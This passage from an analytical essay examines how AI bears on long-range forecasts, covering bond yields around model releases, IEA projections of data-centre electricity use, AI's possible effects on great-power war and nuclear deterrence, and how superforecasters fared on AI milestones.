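Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors didn't think there was a 50% chance of such a change within ten years. They are weak evidence on whether investors saw a 20% chance within thirty years, since many other things can move a rate by 0.7 points. They are also little help in judging Davidson's estimate of over 10% by 2100, or the surveyed economists' forecasts, which involve much smaller changes in growth. And investors might be wrong about AI.

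In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested investors' reactions more directly by examining American bond yields, the rates of return on bonds, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after the releases and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or greater danger. In a simple version of the theory, the fall means investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes had become less likely.

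These results don't show that investors thought AI was bad for growth. Markets react to surprises, so yields could fall after an impressive release if investors had expected a better model. People who fear losing their jobs to AI might also save more, which would lower interest rates even if they expected the economy to grow faster. Other news in the weeks after a release could have affected yields too.

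By October 2026, the ten-year rate was about one percentage point higher than a year earlier. By the formula above, a one-point rise in the real rate would correspond to a new chance of about 10% of great wealth or catastrophe within ten years. But Baker's figure is for ordinary bonds, so some of the rise may reflect expected inflation, and the rest could come from AI companies' borrowing or expectations about the Federal Reserve. A later fall in rates would be just as hard to interpret, because companies would also borrow less to build data centres if investors lost faith in AI.

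## How much AI changes energy forecasts

Data centres use electricity, and if AI makes the economy grow faster, people and companies will use more energy for everything else too. AI can also save energy, for example by running factories more efficiently. The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose projections many governments rely on, estimates that all of these effects will be small for the world as a whole over the next five to ten years, although data centres already cause about half the growth in American electricity demand.

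### How much electricity data centres use

In April 2026, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* estimated that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. It projected that they would use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world electricity. Data centres run websites, video streaming and company databases as well as AI. Those built mainly for AI would use about 465 TWh in 2030, or about 1.4% of world electricity.

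The agency starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. It estimates how much power each type of server draws when idle and when busy, then adds a share for cooling and other overheads. This is more reliable than adding up developers' plans. Large users in Texas, most of them data centres, had requested 63 gigawatts (GW) of grid connections as of December 2024 and over 230 GW as of January 2026. The state's highest electricity demand on record is 85 GW, so developers will clearly not build everything they have applied for.

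Counting servers also avoids having to forecast how people will use AI, which is difficult. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. If one task in ten were replaced by one that uses 100 times as much energy, average energy use per task would rise almost elevenfold, cancelling a year of efficiency gains.

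The largest technology companies planned to spend 75% more in 2026 than in 2025, yet the IEA barely changed its projection of data centre electricity use in 2030. It expected shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections to limit how much of that spending could result in working data centres. Its lowest and highest cases for 2030 are 833 and 1,008 TWh, a difference of about 0.5% of world electricity. For 2035, they are 942 and 1,637 TWh.

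### Why AI matters more in America than in the world

The IEA expects world electricity use to grow by 3.6% a year to 2030, with China accounting for nearly half of the increase. The IEA's later update puts use in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so growth at that rate would add about 5,500 TWh by 2030. The table compares this with the growth in data centres' use. The national totals are approximate, and the US total assumes use of about 4,000 TWh in 2025.

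| 2025 to 2030 | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres' use in 2025 | 485 TWh | 224 TWh | 117 TWh |
| Data centres' use in 2030 | 945 TWh | 426 TWh | 277 TWh |
| Increase in data centres' use | 460 TWh | 202 TWh | 160 TWh |
| Increase in all electricity use | 5,500 TWh | 400 TWh | 2,700 TWh |
| Data centres' share of the increase | 8% | 50% | 6% |

China's data centres will add nearly as much electricity demand as America's, but China's factories, vehicles and air conditioners will add far more than its data centres. A forecast of China's total electricity use could therefore be nearly right even if its estimate for AI were badly wrong.

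Data centres' share of growth depends on how large they already are, how fast they grow and how fast everything else grows:

share of growth = (share of use × data centres' growth rate) / total growth rate

In 2025, this gave:

- **World:** 1.5% × 17% = 0.25 percentage points, out of total growth of 3%. Data centres' share of growth was about 8%.
- **United States:** 4.7% × 22% = 1.05 percentage points, out of total growth of 2.1%. Data centres' share was about 50%, which is also the figure that Razzouk (2026), in *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*, reported from the agency's own data.

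If data centres used no more electricity in 2030 than in 2025, world demand would grow by 3.3% a year instead of 3.6%, and American demand by about 1% instead of 2%. An American power company that ignored AI might build half the new capacity it needed, while one that believed every application for a grid connection might build several times what it needed.

The effects also vary within the United States. If only a tenth of the 230 GW that users had requested in Texas were being drawn at peak demand, the state's record would rise by 27%. The IEA notes that where power plants and lines have spare capacity, a large new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs. Prices are more likely to rise where capacity is already short.

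Demand in one region can affect other countries through the equipment market. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and delivery can take about five years. Approvals of new gas power plants reached a 25-year high the same year. American projects now dominate turbine orders (IEA, 2026). Data centres are only one reason for this demand, but they could still lengthen the wait for turbines in countries that have few data centres.

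### Energy demand from AI-driven growth

The agency worked with economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to estimate how much energy the economy would use if AI made it richer.

1. The economists began with experiments on how much AI helps people with particular tasks.
2. They used each country's mix of industries to turn these results into productivity gains for each industry.
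3. They calculated how gains in one industry would raise demand for other industries' products, at home and abroad.
4. The IEA put the extra output into its models of energy demand for each major economy.

In these models, AI raises world output in 2035 by 1.3–3.8% and energy demand by 0.9–2.6%. The extra energy is 6–19 exajoules (EJ; 1 EJ is about 278 TWh), from roughly what Britain uses in a year to roughly what Japan uses. The IEA's summary gives the increase in energy demand as 1–4%, but this looks like the rounded range for output. The 0.9–2.6% range fits the exajoule figures and the IEA's conclusion that energy demand would rise by less than output.

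Each 1% that AI adds to output raises energy demand by only about 0.7%, because AI's gains are largest in office work such as finance and software, and in rich countries. Energy use per person in advanced economies has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while output per person has risen by a quarter. Under current trends, total energy use in these economies would keep falling to 2035, but the largest AI boost in the models would hold it at today's level. In emerging and developing economies, the same boost would increase the rise in demand from 13% to 16%.

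The IEA concludes that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does. The history of advanced economies supports this. Based on the figures above, they use about a third less energy per unit of output than in the mid-2000s, thanks to better technology and a shift towards services. That reduction is more than ten times the largest AI effect in the models. But AI raises output by at most 3.8% in these models, so they can't show whether policy would matter more than transformative AI.

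The agency also estimates that existing uses of AI could save about 14 EJ a year by 2035, mainly by improving industrial processes, the heating and cooling of buildings, and transport routes. This would require energy companies to adopt AI widely, and those the IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Savings could also shrink if people used more heating or transport because it became cheaper.

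The IEA declined to combine these estimates because the evidence for the data-centre projections is much stronger than for the rest. But the savings and the extra growth both depend on how widely people use AI, so they would probably be large or small together. With slow adoption, growth might add 6 EJ and savings might be close to zero, while with fast adoption, growth might add 19 EJ and savings might remove 14 EJ. The net increase would be 5 or 6 EJ in either case, less than 1% of world demand.

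### The Middle East shock in the World Energy Outlook

The IEA published its annual *World Energy Outlook* on 19 November 2026, nearly nine months into the Iran war. Its main scenarios make different assumptions about energy policy. One includes only policies already in force, another adds those that governments have firmly developed, and a third works backwards from the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C by 2100. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article on the website Carbon Brief, reports that the main scenarios changed little from the year before, despite what the agency calls the largest energy shock in history. Renewables become the world's largest energy source in the early 2040s, and carbon dioxide emissions may already have peaked in 2025.

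The agency also added a case in which countries respond more strongly to the crisis and use of oil and gas falls faster. If shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stays risky for a long time, global demand for oil from that route could fall from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). The drop by 2030 is about 25 EJ a year, compared with growth of 1.7 EJ in data centres' electricity use over the same period. Total oil use would fall by less than 25 EJ because some of the oil would come from elsewhere, but the war still matters far more than AI for forecasts of oil trade.

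The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, compared the Middle East crisis to the oil shocks of the 1970s and expects it to change energy investment worldwide (IEA, *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans*). Fossil fuel demand still falls only slightly in four of the five scenarios in the IEA's outlook (Beer, 2026, *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*).

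Cooling is another large influence. Evans reports that it will cause 40% of the rise in *useful energy* (the heat, cooling, movement and light that people get after losses) over the next decade. Forecasts of world energy demand to 2035 may therefore depend more on air conditioning than on AI.

Like AI, the war affected some regions much more than others. The IEA found that wholesale electricity prices in the second quarter of 2026 were over 30% higher than a year earlier in the European Union and Japan, but almost unchanged in the United States. Bangladesh and Pakistan, which depend on imported gas, had to cut their electricity use. World electricity demand was still on course to grow by 3.6% in 2026, faster than in 2025.

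The outlook is a poor test of whether AI could become more important than these other forces. The IEA said in April that its long-term scenarios include the electricity data centres use but leave out both AI-driven growth and savings from AI. So for the wider economy, the scenarios are close to a baseline without AI.

### If chips and power stop being scarce

The IEA's data-centre projection depends heavily on shortages. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing hardware available for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year. The IEA reports that leading AI chips do 30–40% more work per unit of electricity each year. If both trends continued, AI's electricity use would grow about 1.85-fold a year. AI data centres would go from using roughly 150 TWh in 2025 to about 3,300 TWh in 2030, seven times the IEA's projection. Data centres would then cause nearly 40% of the growth in world electricity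 demand, not far below their present share of demand growth in the United States.

This is very unlikely by 2030. It would take around 600 GW of AI servers, and analysts cited by the IEA think memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new servers a year through 2027. The shortages could ease after that, since a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. The IEA says demand after 2030 could exceed its highest case.

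Power may remain scarce in some countries after chips become plentiful. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) reports that China has added about 50 GW of generating capacity a year since 2010, compared with about 1 GW in the United States. China built one 1,287-mile power line in under three years, while a 732-mile American line took over 15 years to go from proposal to the start of construction. If developers moved their data centres wherever they could get power, a forecast of world demand might still be right even if a forecast of American demand was far too high.

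### An illustration of much faster growth

Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that AI raises world economic growth from 3% to 10% a year between 2030 and 2035, which is still far below the 30% that counts as explosive growth. Output in 2035 would be 39% above the baseline. The table shows the effect on energy demand, assuming baseline demand of about 700 EJ, inferred from IEA figures.

| Rise in energy demand for each 1% of extra output | Energy demand in 2035, compared with the baseline |
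|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10% higher (about 70 EJ) |
| 0.7%, as in the IEA's models | 26% higher (about 180 EJ) |
| 1% | 39% higher (about 270 EJ) |

The middle result is ten times the IEA's highest estimate. The 0.7% might also be too low, because it assumes that AI mostly helps office workers. An economy that grew this fast would probably need AI to build and run factories, mines and robots too, which use much more energy. But people would replace old equipment sooner, and AI might invent more efficient machines, which could reduce energy use.

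Energy supply might not keep up with demand. In the middle case, demand would have to grow almost five percentage points a year faster than in the baseline, while world energy demand grew by only 1.3% in 2025. If power plants and grids could not expand that quickly, energy prices would rise and the economy would grow by less than 10%. A forecaster would then have to estimate economic growth from how fast the world can build power plants.

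Even a small chance of this case can affect a long-term forecast. Giving it a 5% probability would raise expected energy demand in 2035 by 1.3%, about as much as the IEA's whole estimate for ordinary AI-driven growth. A company building a power plant to last 40 years would have even more reason to consider it, since the boom could also come after 2035.

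## How much AI changes war and the balance of power

Wars between great powers are so rare that analysts have no direct way to measure AI's effect on them. Political scientists have had the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other after 1945, and scholars still disagree about how much nuclear weapons had to do with it.

### Whether nuclear weapons kept the peace

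The political scientist John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argued that a third world war would probably not have happened even without nuclear weapons. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few who had lived through it wanted another. The only two countries able to start a world war had both won the last one and were fairly content with the result. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over open invasion. Leaders on both sides also believed that a small war could easily grow into an unbearable one.

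Mueller thought American industry would have deterred Stalin even without the bomb. During World War II, the United States sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks, 12,000 combat vehicles and over half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. Even if Soviet troops had overrun Western Europe, they could not have stopped the Americans from rearming and coming back, as they did against Japan.

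He also pointed to cases that nuclear weapons don't explain well. North Korea invaded the South in 1950 with at least Stalin's acquiescence, despite America's huge lead in atomic weapons. And apart from minor exceptions such as the Falklands War, the 48 richest countries had fought no wars with one another since 1945. Nuclear weapons can hardly explain why Spain and Italy stayed at peace. But many of these countries had an ally with nuclear weapons, so they are not a clean comparison group.

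Mueller distinguished *crisis stability*, in which neither side can gain by striking first in a confrontation, from *general stability*, in which both sides prefer peace so strongly that the military balance hardly matters. For example, the United States could have attacked Canada at any time without fearing retaliation, but had nothing to gain from it. He thought new missiles had weakened crisis stability between the United States and the Soviet Union since the 1960s, while general stability had improved.

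Robert Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), agreed that the superpowers had little to gain from war, but argued that conventional weapons would have restrained them less than nuclear weapons did. Mueller had compared conventional and nuclear war to jumping from the 5th floor and the 50th, saying that nobody content with life would do either. Jervis replied that most people in the defeated countries survived World War II and many prospered, and that the Allies won. A government can hope to win a conventional war quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967, or to negotiate if its losses grow too heavy, but in a nuclear war both sides could lose everything within hours.

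That speed also makes accidents more frightening. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union, and fear of such errors made President Kennedy more cautious. Jervis added that two satisfied powers can still fight, because what one does to protect itself may threaten the other.

### Why decades of peace settled so little

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz offered a third explanation, *bipolarity*, meaning that two states dominated the world. The bomb, the memory of the war and bipolarity all date from about 1945, so comparing the years before and after can't separate their effects.

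We can learn little from the peace alone, as an example shows. Suppose great powers would otherwise have a 2% chance of going to war each year, the long-run historical rate, but war-weariness prevents 90% of those wars and nuclear weapons prevent 90% of the rest. Both 90% figures are invented.

| What restrains the great powers | Chance of war each year | Chance of peace from 1945 to 1988 |
|---|---|---|
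| Neither | 2% | 42% |
| War-weariness alone | 0.2% | 92% |
| War-weariness and the bomb | 0.02% | 99% |

Forty-three years of peace would have been likely with or without the bomb, even though the bomb made war ten times less likely in any given year. Mueller could therefore be right that peace would probably have lasted anyway, and Jervis could also be right that nuclear weapons greatly reduced the danger. Mueller admitted that nobody can rerun those years without the bomb. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, Francis Gavin introduced a reassessment of Jervis's later book on the subject and called the answer to what nuclear weapons do for American statecraft "stubbornly elusive".

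AI is arriving alongside other changes. China has become far richer, and almost nobody in power remembers World War II. If the United States and China fight in the 2030s, historians will struggle to say how much AI contributed. Ten years of peace would also be weak evidence that AI is harmless.

Mueller's reasons for optimism also fit the present less well. China is not content with the status quo over Taiwan. And he listed a few circumstances in which a major war might become possible, such as a great power being desperately afraid of losing an arms race.

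### Ding's theory of how power shifts

AI could also change which countries are powerful without causing a war. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding set out a theory of such changes in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Five scholars debated it with him in a round table, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

According to the older *leading-sector* theory, power goes to the country that dominates the newest industries. Ding argues that it goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, which takes decades. Diffusion depends on what he calls *skill infrastructure*, meaning the schools and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers, as well as a few brilliant inventors. His three historical cases are:

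| Period | Country that gained most | What spread through its economy | Rival with a lead in new industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain | Machinery and factories | None in this case |
| Second Industrial Revolution | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | Germany, in chemicals |
| Late twentieth century | United States | Computers | Japan, in consumer electronics |

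Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different results for it. If leading sectors determined the balance of power, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Ding argues that Japan fell short because computers spread slowly through the rest of its economy, especially services.

The same reasoning makes Ding doubtful about China. Its research spending, scientific papers and patents have risen quickly, but he finds that it lags in software engineering skills and in companies' use of digital technology. He concludes that the United States is better placed to spread AI. In 2023 he argued that China's ability to diffuse technology is much weaker than people usually think, according to an interview published by Lawfare. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (December 2025), he still put implementation ahead of innovation.

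A simpler explanation, from the reviewer David Kang, is that Japan had too few people to match the American economy, whereas China has four times America's population and can match America's total output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He adds that Japan was a serious challenger, since its output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65%.

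Kang's arithmetic still holds for total output, which pays for ships, missiles and data centres. But a large population also needs food, pensions and policing, so China can't spend the same share of its output on power abroad. Forecasting the military balance would require estimating how much output each country has left after meeting these domestic needs.

Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance. He adds that if diffusion takes decades, a country may be losing its lead long before anyone notices, and the theory gives its leaders little help in preventing this. If Ding is right, this delay means AI will barely change the ranking of the great powers by 2031 but could decide it by 2051.

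### If AI supplies its own engineers

Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and can copy itself. In Ding's historical cases, training engineers took a long time. If a country needs a million engineers to spread a technology through its economy and trains 100,000 a year, it needs ten years. If AI can do nine-tenths of the engineering, the country needs only 100,000 engineers, which it can train in one year.

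Computing power could then become more important than education. Companies would still have to reorganise and governments would have to change rules, so adoption might not be ten times as fast. But a country with many chips and few engineers would be in a far better position than Ding's history suggests.

AI that does research could also make a lead in invention matter more. Chinese developers are some months behind American ones, which has little effect on national power while technology advances at its usual pace. If AI compressed a century of progress into ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, a six-month lead would equal about five years of progress at the usual pace, though rivals might steal or copy much of it. This acceleration has not happened outside software, so Ding's theory remains a reasonable guide to the next few years.

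Armies may be slow to change for similar reasons. *Engines of Power* (2021) applies the idea of general-purpose technologies to military power, with electricity as its main comparison. Electricity changed warfare through many uses, such as communications, and its effects depended on wide adoption. By this reasoning, one impressive AI weapon is weak evidence of which country will be stronger once AI has spread through logistics, intelligence, repairs and training.

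### What the wars in Ukraine and Iran can show

Jamming gives both armies in Ukraine a reason to build drones that can attack without an operator. War can therefore drive AI development, but this does not show that AI decides battles. In 2025, RAND argued that the land war in Ukraine depended heavily on which army could take terrible losses without collapsing.

A clear improvement in weapons can leave the balance between two armies unchanged. If autonomy doubles the number of each side's drones that reach their targets, the war becomes bloodier but neither side gains an obvious advantage. The side that adopts autonomy first may gain for a few months, until the other copies it or finds a defence.

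The Iran war is weak evidence about what AI adds to a weapon. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres showed that the buildings AI depends on are vulnerable in wartime, but missiles and drones can hit a large building without AI. A better warning about computers in combat comes from 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air 655, after the ship's crew misread a badly designed combat system. RAND uses the case to argue that a system that sorts information for commanders can make their decisions worse if it gives them false confidence.

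Smaller wars can also spread military skills. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange battlefield knowledge. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and people linked to cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. But the attacks had increased before those reports, and these are examples of human skill spreading rather than AI. Counting drone attacks therefore exaggerates how much AI has changed war so far.

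### Economic power and the advantage of attack

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses several ways in which AI that equals or surpasses humans could make war more likely. One is uneven growth. Writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on one state's rise and another's fear of it. If two economies start equal and AI makes one grow by 10% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be twice as large as the second in under 11 years.

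Nothing like that has happened yet. AI's measured effect on American growth is small. China's rise, which worries American strategists most, began long before modern AI, and the US-China rivalry would exist without AI. Faster growth could also reduce the risk of war by making resources less scarce, though this would help less in a conflict over status or territory.

AI could also favour attackers, for example by helping them invent biological weapons. If conquest becomes easier, states have more to gain from war and more reason to fear being attacked if they wait. The evidence from Ukraine is mixed, since drones help attackers find targets but also help defenders destroy advancing vehicles, and jamming disrupts both sides' drones. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that faster military AI development may not raise the risk of great-power war unless the resulting weapons help attackers more than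 defenders.

China's claim to Taiwan has nothing to do with AI, but AI could greatly change China's chance of taking the island by force. Cheap autonomous drones could sink an invasion fleet, or they could overwhelm the island's air defences before the fleet arrived.

### Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state deters attack because some of its weapons would survive to strike back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that AI could make it much easier to find missiles, warheads and submarines, and so to destroy them in a surprise attack. Other writers fear a missile defence good enough to stop the weapons that survived.

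An almost perfect attack is not good enough. Suppose a country has 200 missiles, and each one's fate is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each missile | Missiles expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

Even with a 99% chance of destroying each missile, the attacker would have an 87% chance of facing at least one surviving missile. This calculation assumes that each missile's fate is independent, but a new detection method might find many at once. The political scientist James Fearon argues that defenders could use countermeasures that even *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, would struggle to overcome. AI might also help states hide their weapons.

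No evidence shows that any state can now use AI to disarm a nuclear rival. But if leaders feared that an enemy could, they might keep their forces ready to launch at short notice, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. They might also hand some launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet "dead hand" system did in part. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep that promise, especially weaker ones that feel they are falling behind.

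Researchers have begun testing how AI might act in such a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates leading language models in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. The results can't be turned directly into a probability of war, because a model's choices in a simulation matter only to the extent that real leaders rely on its advice.

In all these cases, AI would affect a confrontation that started for another reason. It could raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan ends in nuclear war without making the crisis more likely.

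### Misjudgement and escalation

Rival governments can't measure each other's AI capability as easily as they can count planes and missiles. Tests of AI are imprecise, and each side may secretly have broken into the other's computers, so both could expect to win.

Fearon's bargaining theory of war, published in 1995, explains why that is dangerous. Let p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> be the chances of winning that each side gives itself, and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> the cost of fighting to each, as a share of what they are fighting over. No peaceful division of the prize satisfies both if

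p<sub>A</sub> + p<sub>B</sub> − 1 > c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose each side would suffer losses from war worth 15% of the prize. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects war to gain it 45% of the prize on average. Those expectations add up to 90%, so the two can still divide the prize in a way that both prefer to fighting. If uncertainty about AI raises both estimates to 70%, each expects 55%, and no division can satisfy both. Nuclear weapons make the losses so large that the two sides would have to be far more overconfident before a deal became impossible. AI could also make war less likely, by giving governments better information and helping them check whether others are obeying arms agreements.

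Great powers can also stumble into war by backing opposite sides in a smaller one. Kempkey and colleagues break this risk into four parts, which they multiply:

rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposing sides × chance of dangerous escalation × chance that attempts to calm it fail.

They don't put numbers on these, but a hypothetical example shows which matters most. Suppose there are 60 smaller wars a year, close to the 61 conflicts involving a state that researchers counted in 2024. If great powers take opposing sides in 5% of them, 5% of those escalate dangerously and leaders defuse 95% of those crises, there would be about one great-power war every 133 years. If AI-generated disinformation and faster decisions lowered the leaders' success rate from 95% to 90%, the risk would double.

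Small changes in crisis management can therefore matter a great deal, but Kempkey and colleagues claim to know only the likely direction of AI's effect, not its size. Their analysis also assumes that capable AI spreads to smaller states and armed groups. The Cold War is another reason for caution, because its many proxy wars never led to war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to good management of a high risk, though Mueller would say the risk was never very high.

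### Striking before a rival gains a decisive lead

A *preventive war* over AI depends more on AI itself than any other route to war does. A government might attack a rival because it expects the rival's AI to bring that rival lasting dominance, a reason for war that would not exist without AI.

A simple calculation shows what would have to be true. Let p be the chance that the rival will gain dominance, q the chance that a strike would prevent it, L the harm from being dominated and C the harm from the war that the strike would start. A government that weighs only these would attack if

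p × q × L > C.

If L is 80 and C is 60 on the same scale, p × q must be above 0.75. For a leader who thinks the rival's dominance and a successful strike are each 50% likely, p × q is only 0.25. Even a leader certain that the strike would work would need to be more than 75% sure that the rival was about to gain dominance.

These conditions are hard to meet. Few leaders take superintelligence that seriously, and destroying data centres might not destroy a rival's AI programme. Iran hit data centres in Gulf states that had no nuclear weapons, but both leading AI powers have them. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power starting a war over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think the danger would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

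Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues consider it very likely, while Burdette and colleagues consider it very unlikely. The paper suggests that the United States could reduce the risk by convincing adversaries that it would not use its advantage to dominate them. In the example, this would lower L. If the rival expected a loss of only 50, less than the cost of war, attacking would never make sense, even with p and q at 100%. However, it would be hard to make such a promise believable.

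### What forecasts of war say about AI

The table turns the forecasts from earlier sections into rough annual chances so that they can be compared.

| Forecast | Stated chance | Approximate chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power war, from the past 500 years | About two a century | 2% |
| Great-power war, 80,000 Hours, allowing for a decline since 1945 | 45% over 77 years | 0.8% |
| Great-power war, 80,000 Hours, overall estimate | About one in three before 2050 | 1.5% |
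| World War Three, Metaculus | 22% before 2050 | 1% |
| Fighting between China and Taiwan that kills at least 100, superforecasters in 2021 | 14% in five years | 3% |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Metaculus in 2023 | 25% in five years | 6% |

An invasion of Taiwan and a world war are different events, and the Taiwan forecasts are old. If an invasion were 6% likely each year and a world war 1%, at most about one invasion in six would lead to a world war. That is possible, since the United States might stay out or the fighting might stay limited, but the two groups of forecasters may simply have disagreed.

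None of these forecasts gives separate chances for futures with and without transformative AI, so they can't show how much AI matters. At 1% a year, the chance of war by 2040 is about 13%. If transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving by then, the same 13% fits very different beliefs about its effect:

| Effect of transformative AI on the chance of war | Chance without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
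| None | 13% | 13% |
| Doubles it | 10% | 20% |
| Triples it | 8% | 24% |

Even in the last case, a forecast that ignored AI would be only five percentage points too low, because most of the danger would still come from disputes that exist without AI. The forecast would change greatly if transformative AI became nearly certain, rising towards 24%.

### How beliefs about AI shape policy

The United States and China already act on what they expect AI to do. In September 2026, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. Rendall and colleagues quote him and cite his administration's promise to remove regulations that stand in the way of winning. In 2024, a congressional commission had already recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

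China's leaders also treat AI as essential to their geopolitical aims, according to RAND. But in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American leaders are partly preparing for a race that China has not fully joined, and their preparations could persuade it to join. Jervis described the same danger between powers that are content with the status quo, when one side makes the other less secure by trying to protect itself.

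Slogans are an imperfect guide to policy, since the government that promised to win also took Anthropic's best models off the market for a time. Stronger belief in AI raises some dangers and lowers others. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to notice that they are losing control of their own systems. To estimate the chance of an AI-driven war in the next five years, a forecaster may therefore learn more from what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe about each other's AI than from what the AI can do.

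## What the record of long-range forecasts shows

Some long-range forecasts are now old enough to check. The results so far suggest that people who forecast politics and energy well mostly haven't forecast AI well, and that getting AI wrong has mostly not damaged their other forecasts. The second finding is much less certain, because AI has had little time to affect anything else.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

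In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. They chose questions about things that change rarely, but not so rarely that the answers are obvious. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 possible nuclear powers was to test a weapon and declare that it had one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, in places such as Ukraine and Sudan. They spent about a minute on each country.

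The researchers compared specialists in each subject with other well-educated forecasters. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column gives the score a forecaster would get by knowing how often such changes would happen, but not where, and so giving every case the same probability.

| Subject | Specialists | Others | Same probability for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
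| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons predicted which countries would go nuclear clearly better than other forecasters did. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage in their own field. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy on borders also fell about 2.5 times as fast as accuracy on nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that a nuclear programme takes years and leaves evidence that specialists can follow. If expertise helps with one slow-moving part of world politics and not with another, there is little reason to assume that skill in politics carries over to AI.

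None of the questions was about AI, but the internet spread around the world between 1997 and 2022. The forecasters spent a minute on each country, so they can hardly have worked out what the internet would do, yet the nuclear specialists still did well. On some questions, then, forecasters can ignore a major new technology without losing much accuracy, even over 25 years.

This evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan's tests in 1998 came within weeks of India's. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they posed "easy questions in a placid period of history".

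Forecasts of nuclear war show how much a good record can depend on luck. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Forecasters who think a shock is very unlikely look more accurate each year it doesn't happen, but they score worst if it does.

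### How superforecasters did on AI

The people with the best records in political forecasting dismissed fast AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest held between June and October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

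One question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI did so in July 2025. The table gives the chances that each group assigned to this result and to AI's scores on three standard tests, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
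|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
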